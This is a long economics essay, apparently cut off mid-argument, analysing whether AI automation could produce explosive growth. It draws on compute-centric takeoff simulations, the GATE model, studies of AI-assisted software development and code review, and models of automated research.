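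Gradual improvement would eventually produce the same 22 percent gain. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved about 3.6 percent a year faster than people. If the cost of machine work relative to human work falls at that pace, it takes over 60 years to drop from equal to one tenth, and the gain averages 0.3 percent a year. At the 9.5 percent a year they find for the computer industry, the same drop takes about 24 years and the gain averages 0.8 percent a year.

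Jones and Tonetti allow for an "initial jump in productivity" when automation is not smooth. Whether AI causes one depends on why it wasn't already doing a task. If it was too expensive, its price will probably fall below the human wage gradually. If it couldn't do the work, it may be far cheaper than a person on the day it first can. Debugging software seems to be an example of the second case, since GPT-5 could already do some of it for a fraction of an engineer's pay.

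A chip shortage can close such a gap again. If employers bid up chip rents until an AI clerk costs as much as a human one, the insurer saves nothing by switching, and the chip owners collect the difference. Total output still rises, but only as fast as manufacturers can add chips.

### A simulation with a ceiling on automation

The number of years is an assumption in the calculations so far. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead derives it from spending on computing. The central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software. Halving the number of operations an algorithm needs therefore raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

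The more effective compute developers put into their largest training run, the more tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks after a run of 10^32 operations using 2020 algorithms, and all of them after a run 10,000 times larger, at 10^36. At each step, the simulation calculates the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks AI can do and the resulting world output. Part of that output pays for more chips, better chips and better software, which make the next run larger. Spending grows faster once AI can do about 6 percent of tasks, because investors have by then noticed how valuable AI is.

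Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median time for AI to go from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them was about three years, partly because AI speeds up research on chips and software. In a tenth of the runs it took less than 0.8 years, and in another tenth more than 12.5. The simulation produces near-simultaneous automation without assuming it, but the result depends on a very uncertain guess about the gap in effective compute between those two levels, which Davidson thinks could be anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold.

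World output grows faster as full automation approaches. Ten years before full automation, it grows about 3 percent a year, a pace that would double it in 21 years. Growth is about 9 percent five years before and 33 percent two years before. Davidson warns that these rates are probably too high, because in the simulation AI starts work as soon as it is capable and displaced workers change tasks immediately.

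*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a study posted on an online forum, uses the same model to ask what happens if some tasks never become automatable. It leaves the model as it is until AI reaches a chosen share of tasks, and then automation stops forever:

| Most that AI ever automates | How long growth stays in double digits | Peak growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
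| 20% | Never reaches them | 6% |
| 40% | 5 years, from 2044 | 12% |
| 60% | 10 years, from 2038 | 23% |
| 80% | 14 years, from 2038 | 44% |
| 90% | 34 years, from 2038 | 60% |
| 95% | 47 years, from 2037 | 71% |
| 99% | 63 years, from 2037 | 81% |
| No ceiling | Without end, from 2037 | 85% |

With a ceiling of 90 percent, growth stays in double digits for 34 years before the remaining tasks slow it. With a ceiling of 60 percent, it never becomes explosive. Linear interpolation between the results for 60 and 80 percent suggests that growth would reach the 30 percent threshold at a ceiling of about two-thirds. Non-physical work makes up about the same share of American working hours, so if AI did all of it and no physical work, growth would peak close to the threshold. If AI did only the 44 percent of hours that McKinsey considered within reach of AI agents in 2025, growth would peak at about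 14 percent. The comparison is rough because the model weights tasks by their value and counts as cognitive much of the skill in manual jobs, such as a plumber's ability to interpret what he sees.

The results depend heavily on σ. Davidson's best guess is two-thirds, and by the formula for full reallocation, automating 90 percent of tasks could then raise output by up to a thousandfold. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the limit is 27-fold, which would average 10 percent growth a year over the same 34 years. If automation has a ceiling of 60 percent of tasks, the same change in σ lowers the limit from 16-fold to less than fourfold. A lower σ would still leave a burst of growth at the high ceilings, but a much weaker one.

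Capital also limits output. In Davidson's model, machines and buildings do a fixed share of tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. He guesses that if unlimited AI did all cognitive work but no capital were added, output would rise only about sixfold. The decades of rapid growth in the table therefore include a great deal of construction.

In another set of runs, the forum study assumes that every task is automatable in the end but that some need far more compute than the rest. It suggests robotics as an example. Each cell below gives the peak growth rate, followed by the number of years between the first double-digit growth and full automation:

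| Share of tasks that are hard | 1,000 times more compute | A million times more | A billion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59%, 6 years | 59%, 9 years | 60%, 15 years |
| 30% | 56%, 8 years | 35%, 12 years | 35%, 24 years |
| 50% | 75%, 9 years | 45%, 16 years | 37%, 41 years |

With no hard tasks, growth in these runs peaks at 109 percent and full automation takes five years. The peak is higher than 85 percent because the study changed how automation begins. Growth is explosive at some point in every run, even when half of all tasks need a billion times more compute and full automation takes four decades. When there are few hard tasks but they are very hard, growth can peak before full automation because most of the burst comes from the easy tasks.

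So in this model, a long lag in robotics would not by itself prevent a jump in output. This finding depends on the assumption that AI starts doing the easy tasks immediately, which the long-tail runs do not change.

### Adding the cost of rapid expansion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model of the same kind. It keeps the link between training compute and the share of tasks AI can do, but it also makes rapid expansion expensive. As the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets out, adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs

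I + aI²/(2K)

where a is a measure of how hard it is to expand quickly. With a stock of 100 and an a of 2, adding 10 in a year costs 11, but adding 50 costs 75. A similar penalty applies to chips. Output also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land.

GATE lets users choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. By default, workers move to the remaining tasks without friction. Under the alternative, each worker can only ever do one task and produces nothing once AI takes it over. The paper calls this second assumption extremely conservative, but also says that studies of large economic shocks typically find substantial frictions when workers move between occupations, industries or regions. The actual friction is therefore somewhere between the two assumptions, and GATE has no intermediate setting.

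Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. Growth is this high because the automation happens quickly. With the default σ of about 0.6, automating 30 percent of tasks can raise the economy's effective supply of labour about 2.5-fold, and a 2.5-fold increase over five years is 20 percent a year.

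Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic in three ways. Displaced workers stay idle, AI developers collect only part of the benefit of their research, and investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. In this version, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks and still becomes explosive around full automation.

Two results from GATE's default settings are good reasons to doubt its dates. The first is growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The second is world investment in AI of $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output, when the largest actual commitments were around $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the gap, including uncertainty about regulation and robotics, but they cannot identify the main one. If investors were right to spend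 less because the remaining tasks are harder to automate than GATE assumes, GATE's growth rates are also too high.

In announcing the model, Epoch AI also concedes that it lets AI without a body replace people at every task, though many tasks would require robots. But GATE could also understate growth, because it leaves out progress in all technology unrelated to AI. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions, and its range for growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 percent.

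In both GATE and the forum study, growth becomes explosive when AI automates around half to two-thirds of tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because GATE took its link between compute and automation from Davidson. Both models also set σ at 0.6 or more, about twice Jones and Tonetti's value, and neither includes a delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it.

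### From automatable to automated

Output rises when AI starts doing a task, which may be years after it becomes able to. The effect on growth depends less on how long this delay is than on how much it varies. Suppose AI becomes able to do all cognitive work in 2030, and this eventually raises output by 48 percent. If every firm waits exactly five years, the whole increase comes in 2035. If firms adopt AI at an even pace over 15 years, output grows by an extra 2.6 percent a year over that period, without a jump.

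Delays could even bring the gains closer together. Davidson expects firms to take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, which could do more of the installation itself. Firms might then automate the tasks AI could do early at about the same time as the later ones. A commenter on the forum study argues that AI upgrades can spread quickly in cognitive work. A law firm that already uses an AI assistant can replace the underlying model with a software update, whereas a better robot for making cars takes decades to reach every factory.

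People use AI for much less than it seems able to do. Even in computing and mathematical jobs, they use Claude for only a third of the tasks, and they may still do part of those tasks themselves. The forum study argues that if AI does little work today because firms are slow to adopt it, models should assume the same delay for future AI. Davidson's model instead assumes that automation is low because today's AI is weak, and that stronger AI will start work immediately.

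Some of the gap may reflect weaknesses in the models that benchmarks do not reveal. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees. A firm that needs work of that standard cannot yet automate such tasks, so it is not being slow to adopt AI.

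Jones and Tonetti's figures for the past include all such delays because they record what machines actually did each year. In the fastest period, from 1950 to 1975, machines took over 22 percent of the tasks on the list in 25 years. Near-simultaneous automation would mean automating a similar share in about five years, and no period since 1950 comes close to that pace.

#### Chips, buildings and power

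AI also needs chips to run on, and their supply still fell short of demand in November 2026, although spending had risen enormously. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

With a tenth of tasks lagging, a ninefold gain in output would require roughly 130 times as many AI workers as the chips of January 2026 could run on generous assumptions. If the number that chips can run doubled every year, it would reach that level in seven years. Output would still grow by an average of 37 percent a year, so a shortage of chips could rule out a jump within two or three years without ruling out explosive growth.

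Ordinary capital is harder to expand at such rates. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years, though it was catching up with richer countries. Explosive growth would require twice China's best rate, which they think AI could help achieve.

They think land and energy leave more room for growth. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. They estimate that output could rise at least a hundredfold before either ran out, and that growth could be explosive if the transition took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is 26 percent a year, so their conclusion relies on growth being faster in some years than in others.

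#### Rules and resistance

Regulation can keep AI from being used for a task it already does well. GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam in 2023, but when the start-up DoNotPay planned to have it feed live instructions to someone defending a case in court, several state bar associations threatened criminal charges. The forum study gives this example and adds that some banks had barred staff from using ChatGPT, possibly because of strict rules on discussing business outside official channels.

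Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation can hold back something so valuable for several decades. England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. But those bans were meant to stop knowledge from crossing a border, which is hard to police. A rule about who may represent a client in court is easier to enforce, because the court can easily see who is doing it. Rules of this kind also differ between professions and countries, so even when they only delay automation, they spread its effect on world output over time.

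Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulations and no customers to object. If so, the effects would reach those industries long before they reached hospitals and courts.

#### Retraining and the order of events

Workers usually take longer to change occupation than firms take to install software. The example with three inputs, in which cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each account for a third of costs, shows what this does to growth. Suppose AI takes over cognitive work in two years, displaced workers spend the next eight moving into physical work, and the economy then needs another ten to build the equipment they lack:

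| Stage | Years | Output at start and end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over cognitive work | 1–2 | 100 to 119 | 9.1% |
| Displaced workers move to physical work | 3–10 | 119 to 148 | 2.8% |
| Equipment catches up | 11–20 | 148 to 178 | 1.9% |

Including 2 percent of ordinary growth, the economy would grow by about 11 percent a year for two years, a little under 5 percent for the next eight, and about 4 percent in the second decade. Less than a third of the total gain would come in the first two years, because the rest depends on retraining workers and building equipment. If retraining and construction were fast enough to fit all three stages into five years, the same gain would add 12 percent a year for those five years.

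## What happens inside jobs and firms

The calculations so far assume that when AI takes over one task, the worker saves all the time it took and does the other tasks as well as before. But the tasks in real jobs usually depend on each other. A programmer who didn't write the code has to understand it before fixing it, and a manager who gets a report from an AI has to check it. Because of these links, a firm may gain very little from the first tasks it automates and a great deal from the last few.

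### Learning one task by doing another

Employers usually hire people for whole jobs instead of buying each task separately. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell suggests this is because doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Few firms employ separate coders and debuggers, for example, probably because people debug code faster when they wrote it themselves.

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week, and each new feature takes ten hours: four to write the code, four to debug it and two to agree with the customer on what it should do. The programmer finishes four features a week. AI then learns to write the code instantly. If debugging still takes four hours, a feature now needs six hours of the programmer's time. But if the programmer is half as fast at debugging unfamiliar code, debugging takes eight hours and a feature needs ten, as before. The programmer might as well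 go on writing the code. Once AI can debug too, only the two hours with the customer remain:

| Work that AI does | Features a week if unfamiliar code is no harder to debug | Features a week if it takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Coding | 6.7 | 4 |
| Coding and debugging | 20 | 20 |

Some of this unevenness is arithmetic. In the middle column, automating coding adds only 2.7 features and then automating debugging adds 13.3, because the second saving is a larger fraction of the time left. With learning across tasks, automating coding adds nothing, and all 16 extra features come from automating debugging. In a milder case, where unfamiliar code takes six hours to debug, automating coding alone would raise output to five features.

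Trammell calls a cluster of closely related tasks a workflow. When a workflow is only partly automated, people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because doing them helps with the rest. This may be one reason workers use AI for much less than it seems able to do, along with slow adoption and weaknesses that benchmarks miss. It also implies that AI use could rise from low to high quite suddenly.

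In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, Trammell argues that automating two jobs will have more than twice the impact of automating one if machines learn from their own and each other's experience. Hardly any person writes a program, sells it and answers complaints about it, but an AI that did all three could use what it learned from each in the others.

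*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) simulates a related effect, in which data from one task help machines learn others, and its results suggest a limit to such benefits. When tasks are complements, the automated share rises roughly with the logarithm of time, so the years from 10 to 100 add about as much as the years from 1 to 10. Stronger spillovers between tasks give automation a one-time boost but don't change its long-run speed. That boost could still produce a burst of growth if it came quickly.

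How much this applies to today's jobs depends on how much slower people become at the remaining work. Trammell says that a study by Shen and Tamkin found basically the effect he describes. But in the example, the programmer's productivity at debugging has to fall by half to erase the whole gain. An AI that explained its code well might reduce that productivity much less.

### Checking the work of a machine

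The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only one of these steps, a person has to give it instructions and check the result. If AI does the middle three in a row, the person checks only the report, not the data or the analysis that went into it. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain. A longer chain needs fewer checks but gives the AI more chances to make a mistake.

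Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Each of the three middle steps takes a person an hour. Each attempt by AI costs the person half an hour of instructing and checking, and if the result is wrong, the AI starts again. If AI gets each step right with probability p, the expected human time is 30/p minutes for a single step and 30/p³ minutes for a chain of three:

| Chance that AI gets a step right | Person does all three steps | AI does them, person checks each one | AI does them, person checks only the report |
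|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 minutes | 225 | 469 |
| 50% | 180 | 180 | 240 |
| 70% | 180 | 129 | 87 |
| 90% | 180 | 100 | 41 |
| 95% | 180 | 95 | 35 |

A sensible firm uses the arrangement that takes the least time in each row. For such a firm, raising AI's reliability from 40 to 50 percent saves no time, raising it from 50 to 70 percent saves 93 minutes, and raising it from 90 to 95 percent saves six minutes.

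Chains of AI steps can also include steps that people do better. Suppose AI is 90 percent reliable at finding data and drafting the report but only 45 percent reliable at the analysis. Doing the analysis with AI would take an average of 67 minutes of human time, which is longer than a person would need working alone. But giving that step to a person breaks the chain and adds a check, so the three steps take 127 minutes, compared with 82 if AI does them all. A forecaster who compared people and machines one task at a time would wrongly predict that people would keep doing the analysis.

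Demirer, Horton and colleagues argue that firms reorganise abruptly when AI's reliability crosses a threshold. The switch itself saves nothing at first, as with the insurer that replaced its clerks, but each further improvement in AI then saves more than it would have before. Output would therefore jump only if a new model raised reliability from 50 to 90 percent in one go, or if firms put off reorganising until the saving was already large. Both seem quite likely, since AI companies release models in steps and managers don't redesign jobs every month.

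Some jobs are better suited than others to chaining, where AI does several tasks in a row and a person checks only the final result. A lecturer's background research, slides and examples all come before the lecture, so AI could prepare them together and the lecturer could check them once. A tutor does similar work in small pieces between a pupil's questions, so AI may not help the tutor much until it can run the whole lesson.

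To test the theory, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined a US government list of the tasks in each occupation with human ratings of which tasks AI could help with and Anthropic's data on which ones people use AI for. They had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in working order. The tasks AI does tend to be next to one another in that order rather than scattered at random. Among occupations with the same share of tasks AI could help with, AI does a substantially smaller share where those tasks are more dispersed. When similar tasks occur in different occupations, AI is more likely to do them where it also does the neighbouring tasks.

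These results support the idea that adjacent tasks get automated together, though they rely on a language model's estimate of the order in which people do their tasks. They show where people use AI but don't measure how much more people produce with it, so the uneven gains in the table above remain a prediction of the theory.

### Doing fewer tasks better

Automation can also make people better at the tasks they still do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from Kremer's idea that a product's quality depends on multiplying together scores for how well each task is done. They add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on each of the others.

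Imagine a consultant whose reports would earn $1,000 a day if they were perfect. The job consists of research, analysis and presentation, and a machine that scores 0.9 is available for each of the first two. The consultant scores 0.6 on each task when dividing the day among three, 0.7 when dividing it between two, and 0.9 when spending all of it on one:

| Machines | Scores multiplied | Value of a day's work | Added by the latest machine |
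|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | $216 | |
| One | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 | $441 | $225 |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | $729 | $288 |

If each machine costs $250 a day, one alone loses money, but two together bring in an extra $513 a day and cost $500. As the price gradually falls, the firm goes from no machines to two and never has a reason to buy just one. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption. The firm's sales more than triple when it adopts both machines, but at first nearly all the extra money pays for them.

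Skill at the remaining task becomes more valuable, as in Kremer's model, so Gans and Goldfarb expect that partial automation can raise workers' incomes. They also argue that indices which add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate how many people AI will displace. The economist Alex Imas makes the same point in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, using the example of a drummer. A drummer who is on the beat only most of the time isn't good enough, so a machine that does most of the job well can't replace the drummer.

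Some experimental evidence suggests that people work more productively when they have fewer tasks. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment in which supermarket cashiers, who usually scan goods and take payment, alternated between doing both and only scanning. They scanned over 10 percent more productively when they didn't have to take payment, and neither learning nor a different mix of customers explained the difference.

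Giving up a task helped the cashiers but hurts Trammell's programmer. Both results can be right because taking payment teaches a cashier nothing about scanning, while writing code teaches a programmer where the bugs are likely to be. Early gains from AI should therefore be larger in jobs made up of unrelated tasks. In work whose tasks are closely connected, such as software, law or research, more of the gain would come only once AI could do nearly the whole workflow.

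### Twice as many code changes, and who reviewed them

Software is the best place to look for these effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. The first stage, writing code, can change a lot without much effect on the next. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analysed over 30 million sets of code changes by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of new functions in the Python programming language in the United States. It estimated that this raised developers' output, measured by their online code contributions, by 3.6 percent.

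More recent tools have had much larger effects. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

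To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They estimate that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

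Review could not keep up. The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company handled the difference mainly by giving review to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

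The number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had commented on no more than they did, total volume could also have risen only roughly 1.7-fold. Pull requests per developer would then have risen about 13 percent instead of doubling. Human review was therefore close to a strict bottleneck, which the company avoided by automating some of the reviewing and skipping some.

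Whether the escape had a drawback depends on the quality of the code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain over several years. Careful review also became slower. Before the rise in volume, nine-tenths of the changes that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

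Programmers give similar accounts. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how a heavier load can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a dispute over whether people should review code at all. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review in the instructions it gives its AI agents, while others insist that a person must answer for every change.

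He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. It did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Much of the world's important software is old, so the average firm probably gained less.

### From written code to software that people use

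A pull request is an intermediate product, so Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to see how much of the gains reached finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose an earlier comparison group because people who showed no sign of using AI in the same year might have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect.

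They distinguish autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, from agents that work under a developer's supervision and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program for others to use. The increases below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption:

| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
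|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The often-quoted gain of 180 percent is the rounded total for commits. It combines estimates from partly different groups of developers, so any single group may not have seen a gain that large. The release estimates are less certain than the others because they cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. Supervised use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised releases by 29 percent, but the estimates for two competing products were close to zero.

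Developers tend to try new tools when they are about to be busy, which could exaggerate the effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang checked this with two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a lasting rise of 23 percent, some of which may have been a real benefit of the tool. Even if the whole rise came from developers being busier, it would explain only a small part of the 109 percent for supervised agents. The data cover only public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

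#### An elasticity for the software workflow

Demirer, Musolff and Yang model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and new effort, usually human. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A and nothing else changes, output at the next stage rises by a factor of:

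(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.28-fold. Applying the formula five times gives a 9.1 percent increase in releases, close to the 10 percent observed. In this model, even an infinite increase in code would raise releases by less than 9.5 percent, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the benefit that more code could bring.

Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice that limit. They could exceed it because they also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. The improvement from 10 to 20 percent is the best sign in these data that gains grow as AI helps with later stages of a workflow.

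The estimate of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, but it only weakly supports their number. Demirer, Musolff and Yang got 0.25 by fitting two parameters to five points, with the same values at every stage, and they don't claim to have identified the real production function. They also hold human effort at the later stages fixed. If developers put some of the time they saved into reviewing and releasing code, the true elasticity is probably lower than 0.25.

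#### More apps but no more users

New programs also have to find users. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. Yet each month's new apps, taken together, got no more use in their first three months than earlier groups had. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

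Demirer, Musolff and Yang offer two explanations. The additional apps may be poor because testing and polishing still take human effort, or people may not have time to find and try so many. If the first is right, testing and polishing are lagging tasks that AI could still take over. The second is a limit on customers' attention, which better programming tools can't increase. Ratings and downloads are also imperfect measures of value, since they wouldn't reflect improvements to apps people already had.

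#### Practice or better models

The two software studies differ on why the gains grew over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with how much a developer had used AI, and AI users did not clearly pull ahead of other developers after any of three major model releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the effect among early adopters of Claude Code was fairly stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. They attribute the growth mainly to the models.

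Only 36 developers in the study by He and colleagues were still not using AI after the last release, and the study's method can't detect improvements that reached everyone at once. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of better models. Whether gains come from better models or from users' skill affects how suddenly output could rise, because skill builds up person by person, while a new model can reach every user in the same week.

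### When workflows are finished together

In software, lagging tasks are holding back gains today. There is not yet evidence of what happens when AI reaches the end of a workflow, because people still decide what to build, approve many of the changes and publish the result. The small effect on releases is consistent both with AI soon taking over those last steps and with people keeping them for decades. Extending the 30 percent gain would give a wrong forecast in either case. In the programmer example, output stays at four features until AI can debug and then rises to 20, and earlier sales figures can't be used to predict when that will happen.

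Automating every task in one workflow would not make the economy's total output jump. The effect on it would be much like that of automating a single task, which is why even unlimited software would add little.

Output would jump only if many workflows became fully automated within a few years of one another. Law firms, banks and software companies use the same AI models, so an improvement in reliability could bring many of their workflows close to full automation at the same time. But the last step left to humans may be deciding what customers want in software, having a doctor take legal responsibility in medicine, and doing the physical work on site in construction. The more these obstacles differ, the more the dates of full automation, and the gains from it, will spread out.

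## When research is automated too

Research differs from other work that AI might take over because it affects how fast everything else improves. Automating bookkeeping removes the cost of bookkeepers once, while automated research could keep producing better machines, including machines for the tasks that lag. If the extra output then paid for more research, a one-time rise in output could become a lasting rise in its growth rate. That depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much of research still needs people.

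### Machines in the production of ideas

Economists usually start from a model that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built in the late 2010s. One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, who writes about weak links. The other is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University. In their simplest version, people make all the goods, and output is the number of workers multiplied by the stock of ideas, A. Research adds to the stock:

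new ideas per year = research effort × A^φ

The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a constant research effort keeps ideas growing at a constant rate, but if φ is lower, growth keeps slowing. Jones and Tonetti use −2, which they take from earlier work on whether ideas are getting harder to find. At that value, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent.

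Suppose both are growing at those rates when AI doubles research effort, which then keeps growing by 3 percent a year. Ideas at first grow by 2 percent a year. But the easier discoveries run out sooner, so growth falls to 1.3 percent after 23 years and eventually returns to 1 percent. The economy ends up with 26 percent more ideas than it would have had. A one-time speed-up of research therefore also has only a level effect, which takes decades to arrive in full. It would raise growth permanently only if φ were 1.

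Research effort in the model comes from many tasks, which Aghion and colleagues treat as complements. If machines take over some of them and then stop, researchers soon become the scarce input, and the result is a one-time speed-up like the one above. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which works like hiring more of them. The growth rate of ideas then settles at:

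(automation rate / (1 − σ) + growth in the number of researchers) / (1 − φ)

With a σ of 0.3, a φ of −2 and a constant number of researchers, ideas grow by 0.8 percent a year if 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year. They grow by 2 percent a year if the automation rate is 4.2 percent, the historical pace in the computer industry. Growth accelerates only if automation speeds up or reaches the last task.

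Once machines do every research task, research effort can grow as fast as the economy builds machines. Better ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, which find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion that could follow. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any date. In the other, output becomes infinite by a particular date, which can't be taken literally because no real economy could produce infinite output.

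Even full automation of research guarantees neither. If people still make the goods, growth explodes only when φ is above 0, meaning that discoveries on balance make further discoveries easier. With a φ of −2, growth would slow down again unless machines also did much of the production. For a σ of exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues give a condition that covers both activities. Let machines do a share a of production tasks and a share b of research tasks, and suppose that doubling the stock of ideas doubles the output from any given inputs. Growth explodes when:

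1/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ) > 1

The first fraction is the percentage by which output, and the stock of machines it pays for, eventually rises after a 1 percent rise in ideas. The second is the percentage by which ideas eventually rise after a 1 percent rise in machines. Their product is therefore the further percentage rise in ideas that a 1 percent rise eventually produces. If the product is greater than 1, each rise in ideas leads to a larger one. When machines do the same share of both kinds of task, this happens if that share exceeds one-half when φ is 0, two-thirds when φ is −1, and three-quarters when φ is −2.

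If σ is 1, growth could explode while people still did a quarter of all tasks. If σ is below 1, which fits most of the evidence better, automating a fixed share of tasks is not enough unless that share is 100 percent, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit growth.

Some obstacles to growth would remain even if research were fully automated. Research may have slowed partly because each person can learn only a shrinking share of what humanity knows, and AI might escape that limit. It would have no such advantage if research had slowed because the remaining discoveries are rarer. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond, where better fishermen don't increase the number of fish. Physical laws also set limits. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits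 how efficient they can get. Even an AI that improved its own intelligence without limit would make output explode only if it could also raise productivity in physical tasks without limit.

### Which parts of research lag

Davidson's 2021 report treated 30 percent growth this century as a real possibility. Benjamin Jones, in a review of the report, called that rate very unlikely. Part of his argument is that bottlenecks move from production into research. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster and may slow the traffic. Somebody has to invent a faster way to travel, which takes experiments as well as theories because many theories can fit the same facts. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to decide between two theories, it would have to wait years for the result.

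In the review, Jones estimated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise output by 50 percent, while Davidson, in his reply, estimated that output would rise fourfold. Both figures follow from the formula for a one-time gain when no workers switch tasks, with a σ of about 0.37 for Jones's figure and two-thirds for Davidson's. Jones conceded, though, that 30 percent growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible than sustained 30 percent growth.

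Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, later calculated how much AI could speed up a laboratory with a fixed budget. About a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. If AI made all the non-human inputs infinitely productive at what they already do, and σ were 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If it did so for only half of them, with microscopes, telescopes and buildings unchanged, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

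The gain is much larger when AI also takes over researchers' tasks. The laboratory can spend what it saves on the tasks that people keep, so the exponent is the one for full reallocation:

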